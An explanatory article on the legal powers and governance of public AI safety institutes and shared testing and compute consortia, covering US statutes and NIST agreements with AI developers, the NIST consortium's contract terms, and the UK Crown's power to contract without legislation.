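# The legal authority and governance of public AI safety institutes and shared testing and compute consortia

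## What are public AI safety institutes and shared consortia, and what is legal authority?

A public AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its staff test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the model's safeguards hold. Governments have also set up or joined consortia, in which public or private members share testing work, equipment or computing power under common rules.

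An institute usually sees an unreleased model only because the developer agrees to show it, and a consortium has computers to share because its members agree to supply them. Whether these agreements are valid depends on legal authority, the power the law gives a public body, or an official inside it, to act and to make promises. A private company can usually agree to anything lawful, but a public body often has to point to a statute or other legal source that lets it sign. Courts in some countries insist on this more strictly than courts in others.

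### How the institutes began

Public AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced systems, and in September it renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the later institutes to this team. On 26 October the prime minister announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), then the minister for science and technology, reported the change to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* on 2 November, while her government was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

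In the same week, the US Department of Commerce announced an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and standards, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Neither government passed a statute to create its institute. Ministers and officials announced the institutes, moved staff and found money, and the new teams worked with whatever legal powers their parent departments already had.

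Both bodies have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, as the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US centre).

Other governments followed within about a year, placing the work in different kinds of bodies. Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside an existing information technology agency, according to the economy ministry (METI, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Araujo and colleagues report that Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre and that Canada put C$50 million toward an institute of its own. South Korea opened an institute near Seoul on 27 November 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024), within the state-funded research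 institute ETRI (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*).

The Carnegie Endowment noted in June 2024 that the rapid spread of institutes had been nicknamed "the Bletchley effect". In November 2024, technical experts from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

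### What the institutes do

The UK government gave its institute three jobs in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Evaluation is the main job. Testers ask a model questions that would normally take an expert in chemistry or biology to answer. They check whether it could help with a cyber-attack and whether it can complete a long chain of actions without human help. They also try to write prompts that bypass its safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. The institute has published its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run tests in the same way.

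The British institute tests models from the leading developers. An OECD entry on the institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and describes tests both before and after a model's release. According to the founding paper, such tests may miss the limits of what a model can do, so the institute does not certify any system as safe.

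The US centre does similar work but puts more emphasis on national security and foreign competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. The centre helps companies develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download that model, so a tester can examine it without the developer's consent.

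The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) that the US centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Japan's institute chose a narrower role from the start, working on surveys, evaluation methods and standards but doing no research and development of its own.

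### What a consortium shares

Members of a testing consortium pool what they need to measure AI systems. The NIST AI Consortium has more than 280 member organisations, and NIST asks each to contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST announced the group in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed it in May 2026, when it also gave the group six task groups, one of which deals with chemical and biological security. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members have achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings or results.

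Members of a compute consortium share processors, running time on them, and the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), for instance, combines money from the European Union, participating states and private partners to buy and run supercomputers. A supercomputer can also serve many users without a consortium. Isambard-AI, which the British government chose in 2023 as its national AI research resource, has many users but is funded by one government.

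The legal risk depends on what members share. A member who fails to send an expert to a working group causes some delay, but one who stops paying for a supercomputer leaves the others unable to afford to run it.

### A legal person or a unit inside a ministry

Legal personality is the legal ability to own property, sign contracts and be sued in one's own name. Companies, most universities and many public agencies have it, but a team inside a ministry does not. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a developer that signs an agreement with the institute is legally making it with the government. EuroHPC has legal personality under an EU regulation, so it can own a supercomputer itself.

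A division of a government department may be free to choose what it investigates and still have no separate existence in law, so the word "independent" can mislead. The Associated Press, for example, called the US centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Legal status matters when a company that has lent equipment to an institute needs to know whom to sue for its return. If ministers close or rename such a division, the department remains the party to the contract.

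According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, membership of its consortium is also limited to organisations that are legal entities, and individuals may not join in a personal capacity.

### Making agreements and giving orders

Most institutes can make agreements with AI developers but cannot compel them to cooperate. The British founding paper describes the institute as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for decisions to release models. The US centre makes "voluntary agreements" with developers. When Korea's institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, called it a collaborative institution and said it would not be a regulatory agency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The European Union's AI Office is the exception among the network's founding members. It enforces the EU's AI Act and can require information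 from companies that supply general-purpose models and penalise those that break the rules.

Suppose one developer agrees to give an institute two weeks of access to each new model before release, and a rival developer signs nothing. The institute may have a claim against the developer that signed, depending on the wording, but it has none against the rival. A regulator with the power to compel access could demand it from both.

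Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes' place in government has probably helped them negotiate access, because companies that refuse may face stronger enforcement later. This is plausible and may explain why leading companies cooperate. But the pressure comes from what ministers or legislators might do, since an institute without regulatory powers cannot penalise a refusal itself.

### A contract or a statement of intent

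Some agreements are legally binding, meaning a court can order a party to perform or to pay for not performing, while others only record what the parties hope to do. Members of the NIST consortium sign a binding one, called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a US federal laboratory may share staff and equipment with a partner but may not pay the partner. The terms specify the sentence a member may use in public to describe its membership, and NIST states that it will act against members who go beyond it. When NIST changed the consortium's scope in 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment.

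The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is at the other end. In it, leading technology firms promised to monitor their models and commission outside assessments. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) described the commitment as voluntary and "morally binding", but a moral duty gives nobody a claim in court.

A memorandum of understanding falls between the two. It is a written statement of shared intentions that its drafters usually do not mean to be legally binding. Korea's institute signed one with 24 organisations from industry, universities and research when it opened, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Calling a document a memorandum does not settle its legal effect, because two parties can sign a mostly aspirational one that includes a confidentiality clause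 they intend a court to enforce.

Buying a service shows how a public body moves from discussion to legal obligation. In February 2026 NIST published a notice asking which companies could host freely downloadable models for the US centre's evaluations, as Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. The notice was meant to find out what the market could offer and did not commit NIST to anything. NIST planned to ask for price quotations next and then perhaps award a contract. Only that award would oblige anyone to host a model or pay for it.

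### The body's powers and the signer's powers

A public body acts through officials, whose own powers are limited. Actual authority is the power an official holds under law or by delegation, as opposed to the power he or she appears to hold. For example, a ministry might be legally allowed to buy £5 million of computing time, while its rules let a project manager sign contracts only up to £50,000. A project manager who signed the £5 million contract would lack actual authority, even though the ministry had the power to make the purchase.

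The same problem exists on the private side. Consortium members ask NIST whether a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a member's project, may sign the CRADA amendment. The answer is "maybe", because it depends on whether the organisation has authorised that scientist to bind it. A senior title or a leading role in the research is not enough.

In dealings between private firms, the law often protects an outsider who reasonably relied on someone's apparent authority to act for a firm. This protection is often weaker against governments, so an outsider who trusted a confident official may have to bear the loss.

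### Ultra vires

Ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers". A body acts ultra vires when it does something the law gives it no power to do, no matter who signs. Suppose a statute creates a public laboratory and permits it to research AI models and to buy what that research requires. The small company that makes the laboratory's testing software wants to borrow £2 million, but its bank will not lend unless someone else promises to repay the loan if the company fails. The laboratory's director, who does not want to lose the supplier, signs a guarantee. A year later the company collapses and the bank asks the laboratory for the money.

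The laboratory's lawyers reply that the statute allows research and purchases, and that a guarantee of another firm's debt is neither. If the court agrees, the guarantee is ultra vires and usually void, meaning the law treats it as never having had effect. However, a statute can't list everything a laboratory will need to do, so courts commonly accept that a body may also do what is reasonably incidental to its stated purposes. It may rent offices and insure its equipment even if the statute mentions neither. The bank would argue that keeping an essential supplier in business was incidental to research. The laboratory would respond that this reasoning would let it guarantee the debts of much of the software industry.

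The bank could not rely on the director's honesty or on the guarantee having looked like good value at the time. A purchase of computing time would not be ultra vires (beyond legal powers) merely because it was unwise.

Some organisations that want to join the NIST consortium have restricted powers and cannot legally enter into a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST can admit them under a different type of agreement.

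### Appropriation

A body may have the power to make a promise but lack the money to keep it. An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend public money on a stated purpose for a stated time. If a legislature votes the invented laboratory £10 million to test AI models next year, the laboratory may not spend more than that or use the money to build a car park. It also may not keep unspent money for the following year unless the legislature allows it.

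Long projects are hard to fund under this arrangement. The laboratory might join a compute consortium, as its statute plainly allows, and promise £2 million a year for five years. The consortium has to order the processors now, but the laboratory's appropriation covers only the first payment. The other four depend on future votes, and by then the legislators may have lost interest in AI or been replaced.

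Anyone who signs an agreement with an institute or a consortium therefore has three questions to ask. What can the body, and the person signing for it, lawfully agree to? If either lacked the power to sign, what happens to the agreement and to any money, equipment or data already transferred? If both had the power, which promises can each side enforce?

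## What can the US centre sign, and under which statutes?

Congress has never passed a statute creating the US centre, although some members have introduced bills that would. The centre is a unit of NIST, so its agreements with developers rely on powers that Congress gave to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce.

The executive branch sets the centre's tasks. A 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security made it the government's main contact for voluntary testing of developers' models, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024). Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce under President Trump, later gave it much the same role, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026; CAISI was the centre's name at the time). Such directions determine what officials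 work on, but their power to sign agreements with companies has to come from NIST's statutes.

### NIST's general powers

Most of those statutes are in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the US Code, the official collection of federal laws arranged by subject. Lawyers write "15 U.S.C. 272" for section 272 of that title. That section establishes NIST and gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director and may "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of the NIST statute.

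The statute then lists NIST's functions, several of which fit the testing of AI models. NIST may help industry develop measurements, and may itself develop methods for testing equipment and systems. It may also work with companies, other agencies and foreign governments on standard practices. A second list adds the study of computer systems and allows NIST to accept visiting researchers, cash donations and equipment from industry. It ends with any similar activity that the director considers appropriate. Neither list is exhaustive, because one is introduced by "including" and the other by "among other things".

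Paragraph (b)(4) lets NIST enter into contracts, CRADAs, grants, cooperative agreements "or other transactions" on whatever terms it considers appropriate. Each agreement must be necessary for NIST's work and further the purposes of the statute. Renting processors to run a model during an evaluation would easily meet both conditions, but paying a developer's general running costs would be much harder to justify.

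### The AI statute of 2021

Section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in January 2021, deals with AI directly. It requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI systems and a framework for reducing their risks. NIST's director may also support research on benchmarks, auditing methods, and ways to measure safety and robustness, including how well a system withstands deliberate attacks. In August 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds, controlled environments for examining how AI systems fail or how someone might attack them.

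The section does not mention the centre, which opened almost three years after the section became law. One paragraph lets the director support "institutes", but these are research institutes described in another part of the code.

Much of the centre's work easily fits this language. Trying to break a model's safeguards tests its robustness, and asking whether the model could help with a cyber-attack measures its abilities. The centre's assessments of foreign AI and international competition fit less well. A critic could call them intelligence work, since their main product is advice to the government about a rival country. NIST could reply that it learns how to measure models by measuring them, whoever made them, and that section 272 lets it advise the government on technical problems. Section 272 is worded broadly enough that this reply is probably sufficient.

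The two sections give NIST no power to demand a model from a developer or delay the model's release. Congress also required the risk framework to be voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require specific technology products.

When companies give NIST information for its voluntary standards on protecting critical infrastructure from cyber-attack, section 272 forbids federal, state and local agencies to use that information to regulate anyone. An electricity company can therefore tell NIST about a weakness in its network for that project without regulators being able to use the information against it. Section 278h-1 gives no such protection to an AI developer that lets NIST test its model, so the developer must find it in its agreement or in another law.

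The AI section also authorises funding, from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025. These are only amounts that Congress may later appropriate. The section gives no figure for later years, but this does not end NIST's powers, because it sets no expiry date for them.

### May NIST use other transactions?

An other transaction is a federal agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or CRADA. Agencies like it because many standard rules for federal contracts and grants do not automatically apply, so the parties can negotiate terms on ownership and payment. An agency needs permission from Congress to use one.

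Two provisions appear to let NIST enter into other transactions. The AI section has included the words "or other transactions" since 2021. Congress added them to the general contracting power in August 2022 by rewriting paragraph (b)(4), which had previously covered contracts, CRADAs, grants and cooperative agreements.

Congress very probably thought it had given NIST the power to enter into other transactions, because the 2022 law also ordered the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress a yearly report on the use of that power. Under a note in the U.S. Code, the report must cover when NIST used its "other transactions authority", why it needed to, and how it kept the arrangement under proper oversight. The drafting still leaves some room for argument, because both provisions allow NIST to make "such contracts, including" the other kinds of agreement. A sceptic could say that an other transaction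 must then be a kind of contract.

Section 4659, headed *Additional authorities* in the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Commerce use other transactions to carry out the department's responsibilities "under this chapter", which concerns semiconductors. *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's*, a list compiled by MITRE, a non-profit that advises federal agencies, overstates this power when it cites section 4659 as the department's authority and adds "No limitations or restrictions." The centre could not safely rely on section 4659 for a general agreement to test a chatbot, but it would not need to, because NIST's own two provisions cover the work.

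NIST has used the semiconductor power. In September 2025, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) invited proposals for microelectronics research lasting up to five years and said NIST would make the awards as other transactions under section 4659. When NIST (2026) revised the invitation in April, it listed section 272 among its legal authorities. NIST does not appear to have described any of the centre's deals with AI developers as an other transaction.

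### Four ways to work with a partner

Suppose the centre wants to know how easily people can jailbreak a new model. If it hires a security firm to try this, it signs a procurement contract, because it is buying a service for the government's own use. If it funds a university to develop better jailbreaking tests for everyone to use, and its own scientists take a substantial part in the work, it signs a cooperative agreement.

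The centre could instead sign a CRADA to run the tests jointly with the model's developer. Each side would supply staff and equipment, and no federal money would go to the developer. An other transaction would suit a project in which the centre pays several companies in stages to build a shared testing facility, after negotiating who may use the software.

The main differences are these:

| Instrument | Who may pay | Who owns inventions | What stays confidential |
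|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | NIST pays the contractor | The contractor usually keeps ownership and gives the government a free licence | What the contract and general disclosure law protect |
| Cooperative agreement | NIST funds the recipient | The recipient usually keeps ownership and gives the government a free licence | What the agreement and general disclosure law protect |
| CRADA | The partner may pay NIST, but NIST may not pay the partner | Each side can keep what its own staff invent, and the partner can choose an exclusive licence to NIST's share | The partner's trade secrets, and some results for up to five years |
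| Other transaction | Either side, as they agree | As they agree | What the agreement and general disclosure law protect |

Section 3710a of the U.S. Code, which governs CRADAs, lets a federal agency permit the director of a laboratory to sign one. The power therefore passes from the Department of Commerce to NIST's director, and then to anyone the director authorises. The department can reserve 30 days in which to reject an agreement or require changes. A later section covers what happens when an official signs without permission.

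The laboratory may use a partner's payments to hire staff outside the agency's usual limits on headcount. In principle, a developer could pay the salaries of federal employees who study its models. The statute directs agencies to review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest. Its examples cover present and former employees who negotiate licences or agreements with the government, but not a laboratory that has come to depend on a partner's money.

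The partner keeps anything its own employees invent, normally in exchange for giving the government a free licence to use it. For inventions by laboratory staff, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field. When a CRADA has several partners, they have to divide that option among them, so with hundreds of partners it is worth much less to each one.

AI developers probably care most about confidentiality. Under section 3710a, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from its partner, and this protection has no fixed end. The laboratory may also withhold results of the research itself for up to five years, even from Freedom of Information Act requesters, but only if the results would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend this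 period to as much as 30 years for information that needs longer protection to reach the market.

If the centre tested an unreleased model under a CRADA and the developer told it how the model's safeguards work, the centre would have to keep that information secret. If the centre's own tests then exposed a flaw, it could keep the finding secret for five years, but it would not have to unless the agreement required it.

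### What the consortium agreement binds members to

NIST has published a model agreement for only one part of the centre's early work with industry, the consortium. Its invitation appeared in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, on 2 November 2023 and promised qualifying applicants a template of the consortium CRADA, which followed in December. NIST wrote on a slide at a workshop for interested organisations that "everyone signs the same one".

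Clause 2.2 of the template covers authority to enter the agreement, which for NIST comes from section 3710a. A member still has to check its own rules on who may sign, because stating in the agreement that a party has authority does not give it that authority.

Clause 3.2 requires reasonable efforts. If a member agrees to help design a test for biological risks and its only specialist resigns, failure to produce the test does not by itself break the agreement. The member would be in a weaker position if it had never assigned anyone to the work.

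Under clause 3.3, NIST pays the members nothing, as section 3710a requires. Each member is asked to pay $1,000 a year under clause 3.5. If all of the more than 280 organisations paid, the total would be roughly $280,000, about 3% of the centre's reported $10 million budget. The members' expertise, data and models should be worth far more to NIST, but it is harder to put a price on one of these contributions if a member fails to provide it.

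Clause 3.7 gives NIST the final decision. Members can argue for a different approach, and a large company may have influence because its staff know the subject, but members cannot outvote NIST. A company that wants joint control over a project needs a different agreement.

Clause 4.6 keeps the results of national-security tests on specific models out of the consortium. Without it, a developer might hesitate to let the government test an unreleased model while its competitors sat in the same working groups. Anthropic was in this position, since NIST (2024) listed it among the first members in February, six months before it signed its own testing agreement with the centre. Other members could work with Anthropic on general methods, but membership gave them no right to see its models' national-security test results.

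Clause 6.1 requires amendments to be identical for all members. NIST took this approach with the 2026 amendment, sending a draft to every original member whose agreement was still active. A member that objects to a change can't keep the old terms, but it can leave on 30 days' notice under clause 6.2.

Clause 7.8 limits the damages that one party can recover from another. This protects a small university that makes an expensive mistake, but a member that suffers a large loss may have to bear much of it. The agreement runs until January 2029, five years after the consortium began work.

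These terms make the consortium easy to join and leave, which helps to explain how so many organisations could sign. They also make it poorly suited to work that depends on a particular member staying. A task group could not safely plan two years of work around one company's data when the company can withdraw it after a month.

The 2026 amendment has stricter rules on participants and publicity. A member must name every individual who takes part, even informally, and a new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send NIST any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. NIST's FAQs about these rules mention no change to the fee, the notice period or the limit on damages.

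### Testing a model without a CRADA

NIST has also published its *Data Transfer Agreement*, which shows how it can test a company's model under its general powers. This covers a smaller programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, run by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The agreement rests on sections 272 and 278h-1 and does not mention the CRADA statute.

Under this agreement, a company gives NIST software and passwords that connect testers to its chatbot, which keeps running on the company's servers. The testers check whether the chatbot works as claimed, try to make it misbehave, and watch how ordinary people use it for tasks such as planning meals. NIST agrees to delete the connecting software within 60 days of the project's end, except for one secure copy for its records.

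The rules on results differ greatly from the consortium's. NIST may publish anonymised conversations and scores at its discretion, while the company may publish only its own chatbot's replies. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice, but NIST can go on using the replies it has already collected, so a company that dislikes its early scores cannot take them back by withdrawing.

For liability, the agreement refers to existing federal statutes, including the Federal Tort Claims Act, which governs claims against the government for wrongs by its employees, and the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not provided. The agreement also describes the testing as exploratory research and rules out its use for oversight or certification.

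The signature block names the deputy director of NIST's Technology Partnerships Office. Only that office issues copies for signature, and it also sent out the consortium amendments. A company may therefore spend months talking to NIST scientists who have no authority to sign an agreement.

### The agreements with individual developers

The centre announced its first two agreements with AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reported that the memoranda would give the centre access to major new models before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on evaluating the models' abilities and risks,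 and on reducing those risks.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The May 2026 release gives the fullest public account of the terms. In it, NIST describes access to models before developers release them, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers often supply models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives regular feedback.

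NIST also describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary. If the agreements match that description, they do not require a developer to fix a serious weakness it learns of.

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the text of these agreements, so outsiders cannot check how long before release a developer has to provide a model, whether it can choose which version to send, or whether the centre may publish an unfavourable result without its consent. The law on CRADAs requires an agency to keep a record of every one it signs, but does not require it to publish them.

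It is also unclear what kind of instrument each agreement is. The 2024 documents were memoranda of understanding (MOUs). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called them "non-legally binding agreements", but this was a journalist's explanation of what a memorandum usually is. When NIST announced the new agreements in 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST's release uses only the word "agreements", which doesn't identify the type of instrument.

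The memoranda look unusual compared with NIST's own guidance. *Agreement Authorities*, a NIST table from December 2023, describes a memorandum of understanding as non-binding and lists it for use with state agencies and public universities, but not companies. For companies, the table lists confidentiality agreements, CRADAs and a simpler research collaboration agreement, under which the two sides exchange materials and information but NIST accepts no money and gives no options on licences. The table may be incomplete, or NIST may have made an exception for a new kind of partnership.

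The choice of instrument affects the legal protection for a developer that hands over a model without its safeguards. Someone who stole the model could use it for the attacks that the centre is trying to prevent. Under a CRADA, section 3710a would require NIST to protect the developer's secrets. A developer with only a memorandum would need another source of protection, such as a separate confidentiality agreement or the ordinary exemption for trade secrets in the Freedom of Information Act.

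It seems unlikely that five large companies would sign without any binding protection. They may have signed confidentiality agreements alongside the main documents, or the memoranda may contain binding clauses. Either would be lawful, since NIST uses its general contracting power for confidentiality agreements with companies. The public record does not show whether the promise to provide access is also binding.

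The agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data without revealing it, is the exception. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explicitly identifies it as a CRADA. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to evaluate an AI system when the model, the test questions or the underlying data must stay secret.

For example, a hospital might want to know how well a model reads its patients' records without sending them to the developer, while the developer won't share the model. OpenMined's software could let them run the test without sharing either the records or the model. NIST's agreement with OpenMined is a CRADA, so the statute sets some of its terms, even though NIST has not published the text. NIST cannot pay OpenMined for its part in the work and must keep OpenMined's trade secrets confidential.

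## Where do institutes outside the United States get the power to contract?

NIST signs agreements under specific sections of the US Code, but no Act of Parliament lists UK AISI's powers. UK AISI still makes agreements with leading American developers, because English law treats central government as a legal person that can contract without a statute. Australia's highest court rejected much the same idea in 2012. The European Union's AI Office relies on powers that the EU's treaties give the Union, and the institutes in South Korea, Japan and Singapore use the legal powers of the organisations that house them.

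### Who is the party to a British agreement?

Ministers have renamed and moved UK AISI without legislation. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave the institute its present name in a written statement to the UK Parliament. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run the institute from the start. The government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

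A week before the break-up, DSIT (2026) listed the public bodies it was responsible for. The list includes the Met Office and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, but not UK AISI, which was a team inside the department. The party to the institute's contracts is therefore the Crown, which here means the executive government.

*Demystifying the Crown* (MacKenzie, 2008) explains the arrangement from a government barrister's point of view. Most senior ministers hold the office of Secretary of State, which is a corporation sole, meaning that the law treats the office as a person separate from whoever holds it. A contract signed by one Secretary of State therefore binds the next, and the other party can usually assume it is dealing with the Crown as a whole. In *Town Investments* (1978), for example, the House of Lords decided that the Crown was the tenant of offices a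 minister had leased, even though another department's staff worked there.

Courts do not always treat the Crown as a single body when deciding what it knows. Maureen Hinchey received too much disability benefit because the office that paid her did not know that another office had ended her entitlement. The House of Lords held in 2005 that she had to repay the money, because the first office was not presumed to know what the second office knew. By analogy, a developer that tells UK AISI about a dangerous flaw should not assume that it has told the rest of government.

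When ministers reorganise departments, they normally make an order that transfers property, rights and liabilities from one Secretary of State to another. The effect depends on the wording of each order, so MacKenzie sees no reason to object when a company asks for a clause binding the minister's successors. A developer that signed with the science secretary in 2025 without such a clause has to read the transfer order to find out which minister is now party to its agreement.

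Ministers do not have to sign everything themselves. In *Carltona* (1943), the owner of a factory challenged its requisition because an official had made the decision and the commissioners named in the law had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition because public business would stop if ministers had to take every decision in person. Under the *Carltona* principle, a suitably senior official acts as the minister rather than as the minister's delegate.

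Many departments list which grades may sign each kind of document. MacKenzie's department let civil servants sign contracts but required a minister to sign statutory instruments. Where a department has no list, the test is whether officials of the signer's grade normally act for the minister.

Ministers sign some agreements for political reasons. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra in May 2026 on cooperation between the British and Australian institutes. His signature shows that the government supported the memorandum, but not that either side intended to be legally bound.

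A company with a claim under a binding agreement can sue the government as of right. Before the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, it needed the monarch's permission.

### Does the Crown need a statute?

British government lawyers have long traced their view of the power to contract to a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, the official in charge of drafting legislation. Ministers wanted to know whether they needed legislation to give departments new functions. Ram distinguished ministers from bodies that Parliament creates, such as local councils, which have only the powers a statute gives them. For a government department, he wrote, "one must look at the statutes to see what it may not do".

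The government did not publish the memorandum until 2003. By then officials had developed a broader version, the "Ram doctrine". The Treasury summed it up as the idea that ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's 2013 report, *The pre-emption of Parliament*, collected evidence against the doctrine. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, called it "a fabrication", since Ram had claimed only that government could do things reasonably ancillary to its functions. Sir Jeffrey Jowell, a constitutional lawyer, called it "a constitutional heresy".

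The committee concluded that the government should stop using the phrase. A private person may spend money irrationally, but a minister spends public money and must comply with public law, human rights law and the rules on financial propriety. However, the committee accepted that the Crown has common-law powers, which come from judges' decisions rather than statutes. Among its witnesses, Lord Lester, a human rights barrister, limited these powers to supporting acts such as making contracts and paying salaries, while the Attorney General thought they went further.

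MacKenzie had defended the broad view five years earlier. She accepted that its critics had an interesting case for changing the law, but thought they were wrong about what the law was.

The courts have supported the government's actions more firmly than its reasoning. In *ex parte C* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld a list that the health secretary kept of people unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one. Lady Justice Hale reasoned that a private person could have kept the same list and that keeping it did not by itself interfere with anyone's rights.

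In *Shrewsbury and Atcham* (2008), two councils challenged the local government secretary because she had begun to reorganise councils before Parliament passed the necessary legislation. The Court of Appeal considered itself bound by *ex parte C* and held that she had acted lawfully. West and Manning (2008) noted in *Trouble in the shires* that her steps still had no legal effect until Parliament acted. Similarly, an institute without a statute can study a model and publish its opinion but cannot change what the developer is legally allowed to do.

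Lord Justice Carnwath, one of the judges, had doubts about the reasoning. He had some sympathy with the older view that ministers have only two sources of power, statute and the royal prerogative (the monarch's remaining powers, which ministers now use for such things as making treaties). He regarded contracting as a supporting power that a government needs to carry out its functions, which does not settle what those functions are. In his view, the Crown may use its powers only for the public benefit and for "identifiably 'governmental' purposes". His remarks were not part of the basis for the decision, and another judge, Lord Justice Richards, distanced himself from them.

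Five years later, the Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question in *New London College* (2013). Colleges that wanted to teach foreign students needed a Home Office licence to sponsor them, and the conditions for licences were in official guidance, not legislation. Two colleges that had failed to get or keep the status they wanted argued that the system had no legal basis.

In the judgment, Lord Sumption wrote that the Crown has some general administrative powers that need no statute, but that their extent is controversial. He doubted whether comparing the Crown with a natural person makes sense for governmental action, as opposed to "purely managerial acts" such as making contracts and hiring staff. He did not have to decide the question, because he found that the immigration statute implied a power to vet sponsors.

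Lord Carnwath, by then also on the Supreme Court, reached the same result on a more specific ground, the minister's statutory duty to make arrangements for admitting students. He said he knew of no authority for a power based merely on a minister's general responsibilities. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source” of governmental authority* (2013) called the disagreement over non-statutory powers "of largely academic interest only" in that case, since both judges relied on the statute. Administrative Law Matters' *I contract, therefore I am* pointed out that Lord Carnwath's test of what is reasonably incidental also let him imply a power to revoke licences. A stricter test of necessity might have required Parliament to provide for revocation expressly.

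This decision helps UK AISI less than it helped the Home Office, because UK AISI has no statute from which a court could imply a power to test models. It therefore has to rely more heavily on *ex parte C*. But a challenge to one of its ordinary contracts would probably fail. Both sides of the argument accept that the Crown can buy computing time, and Lord Carnwath would very likely regard testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon as a governmental purpose. The contracts would be harder to defend if a minister used them to impose a policy that Parliament had not approved.

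### What the Crown's power does not cover

Parliament can displace the Crown's common-law powers by legislating on the same subject. In the Pergau Dam case (1995), the foreign secretary had agreed to help pay for a dam in Malaysia, mainly for commercial and political reasons. A statute allowed overseas aid for development or welfare. The court held that the payment was unlawful because it had no developmental purpose. MacKenzie points out that the government could not rely on the common law instead, because the statute had fully defined the power to give aid.

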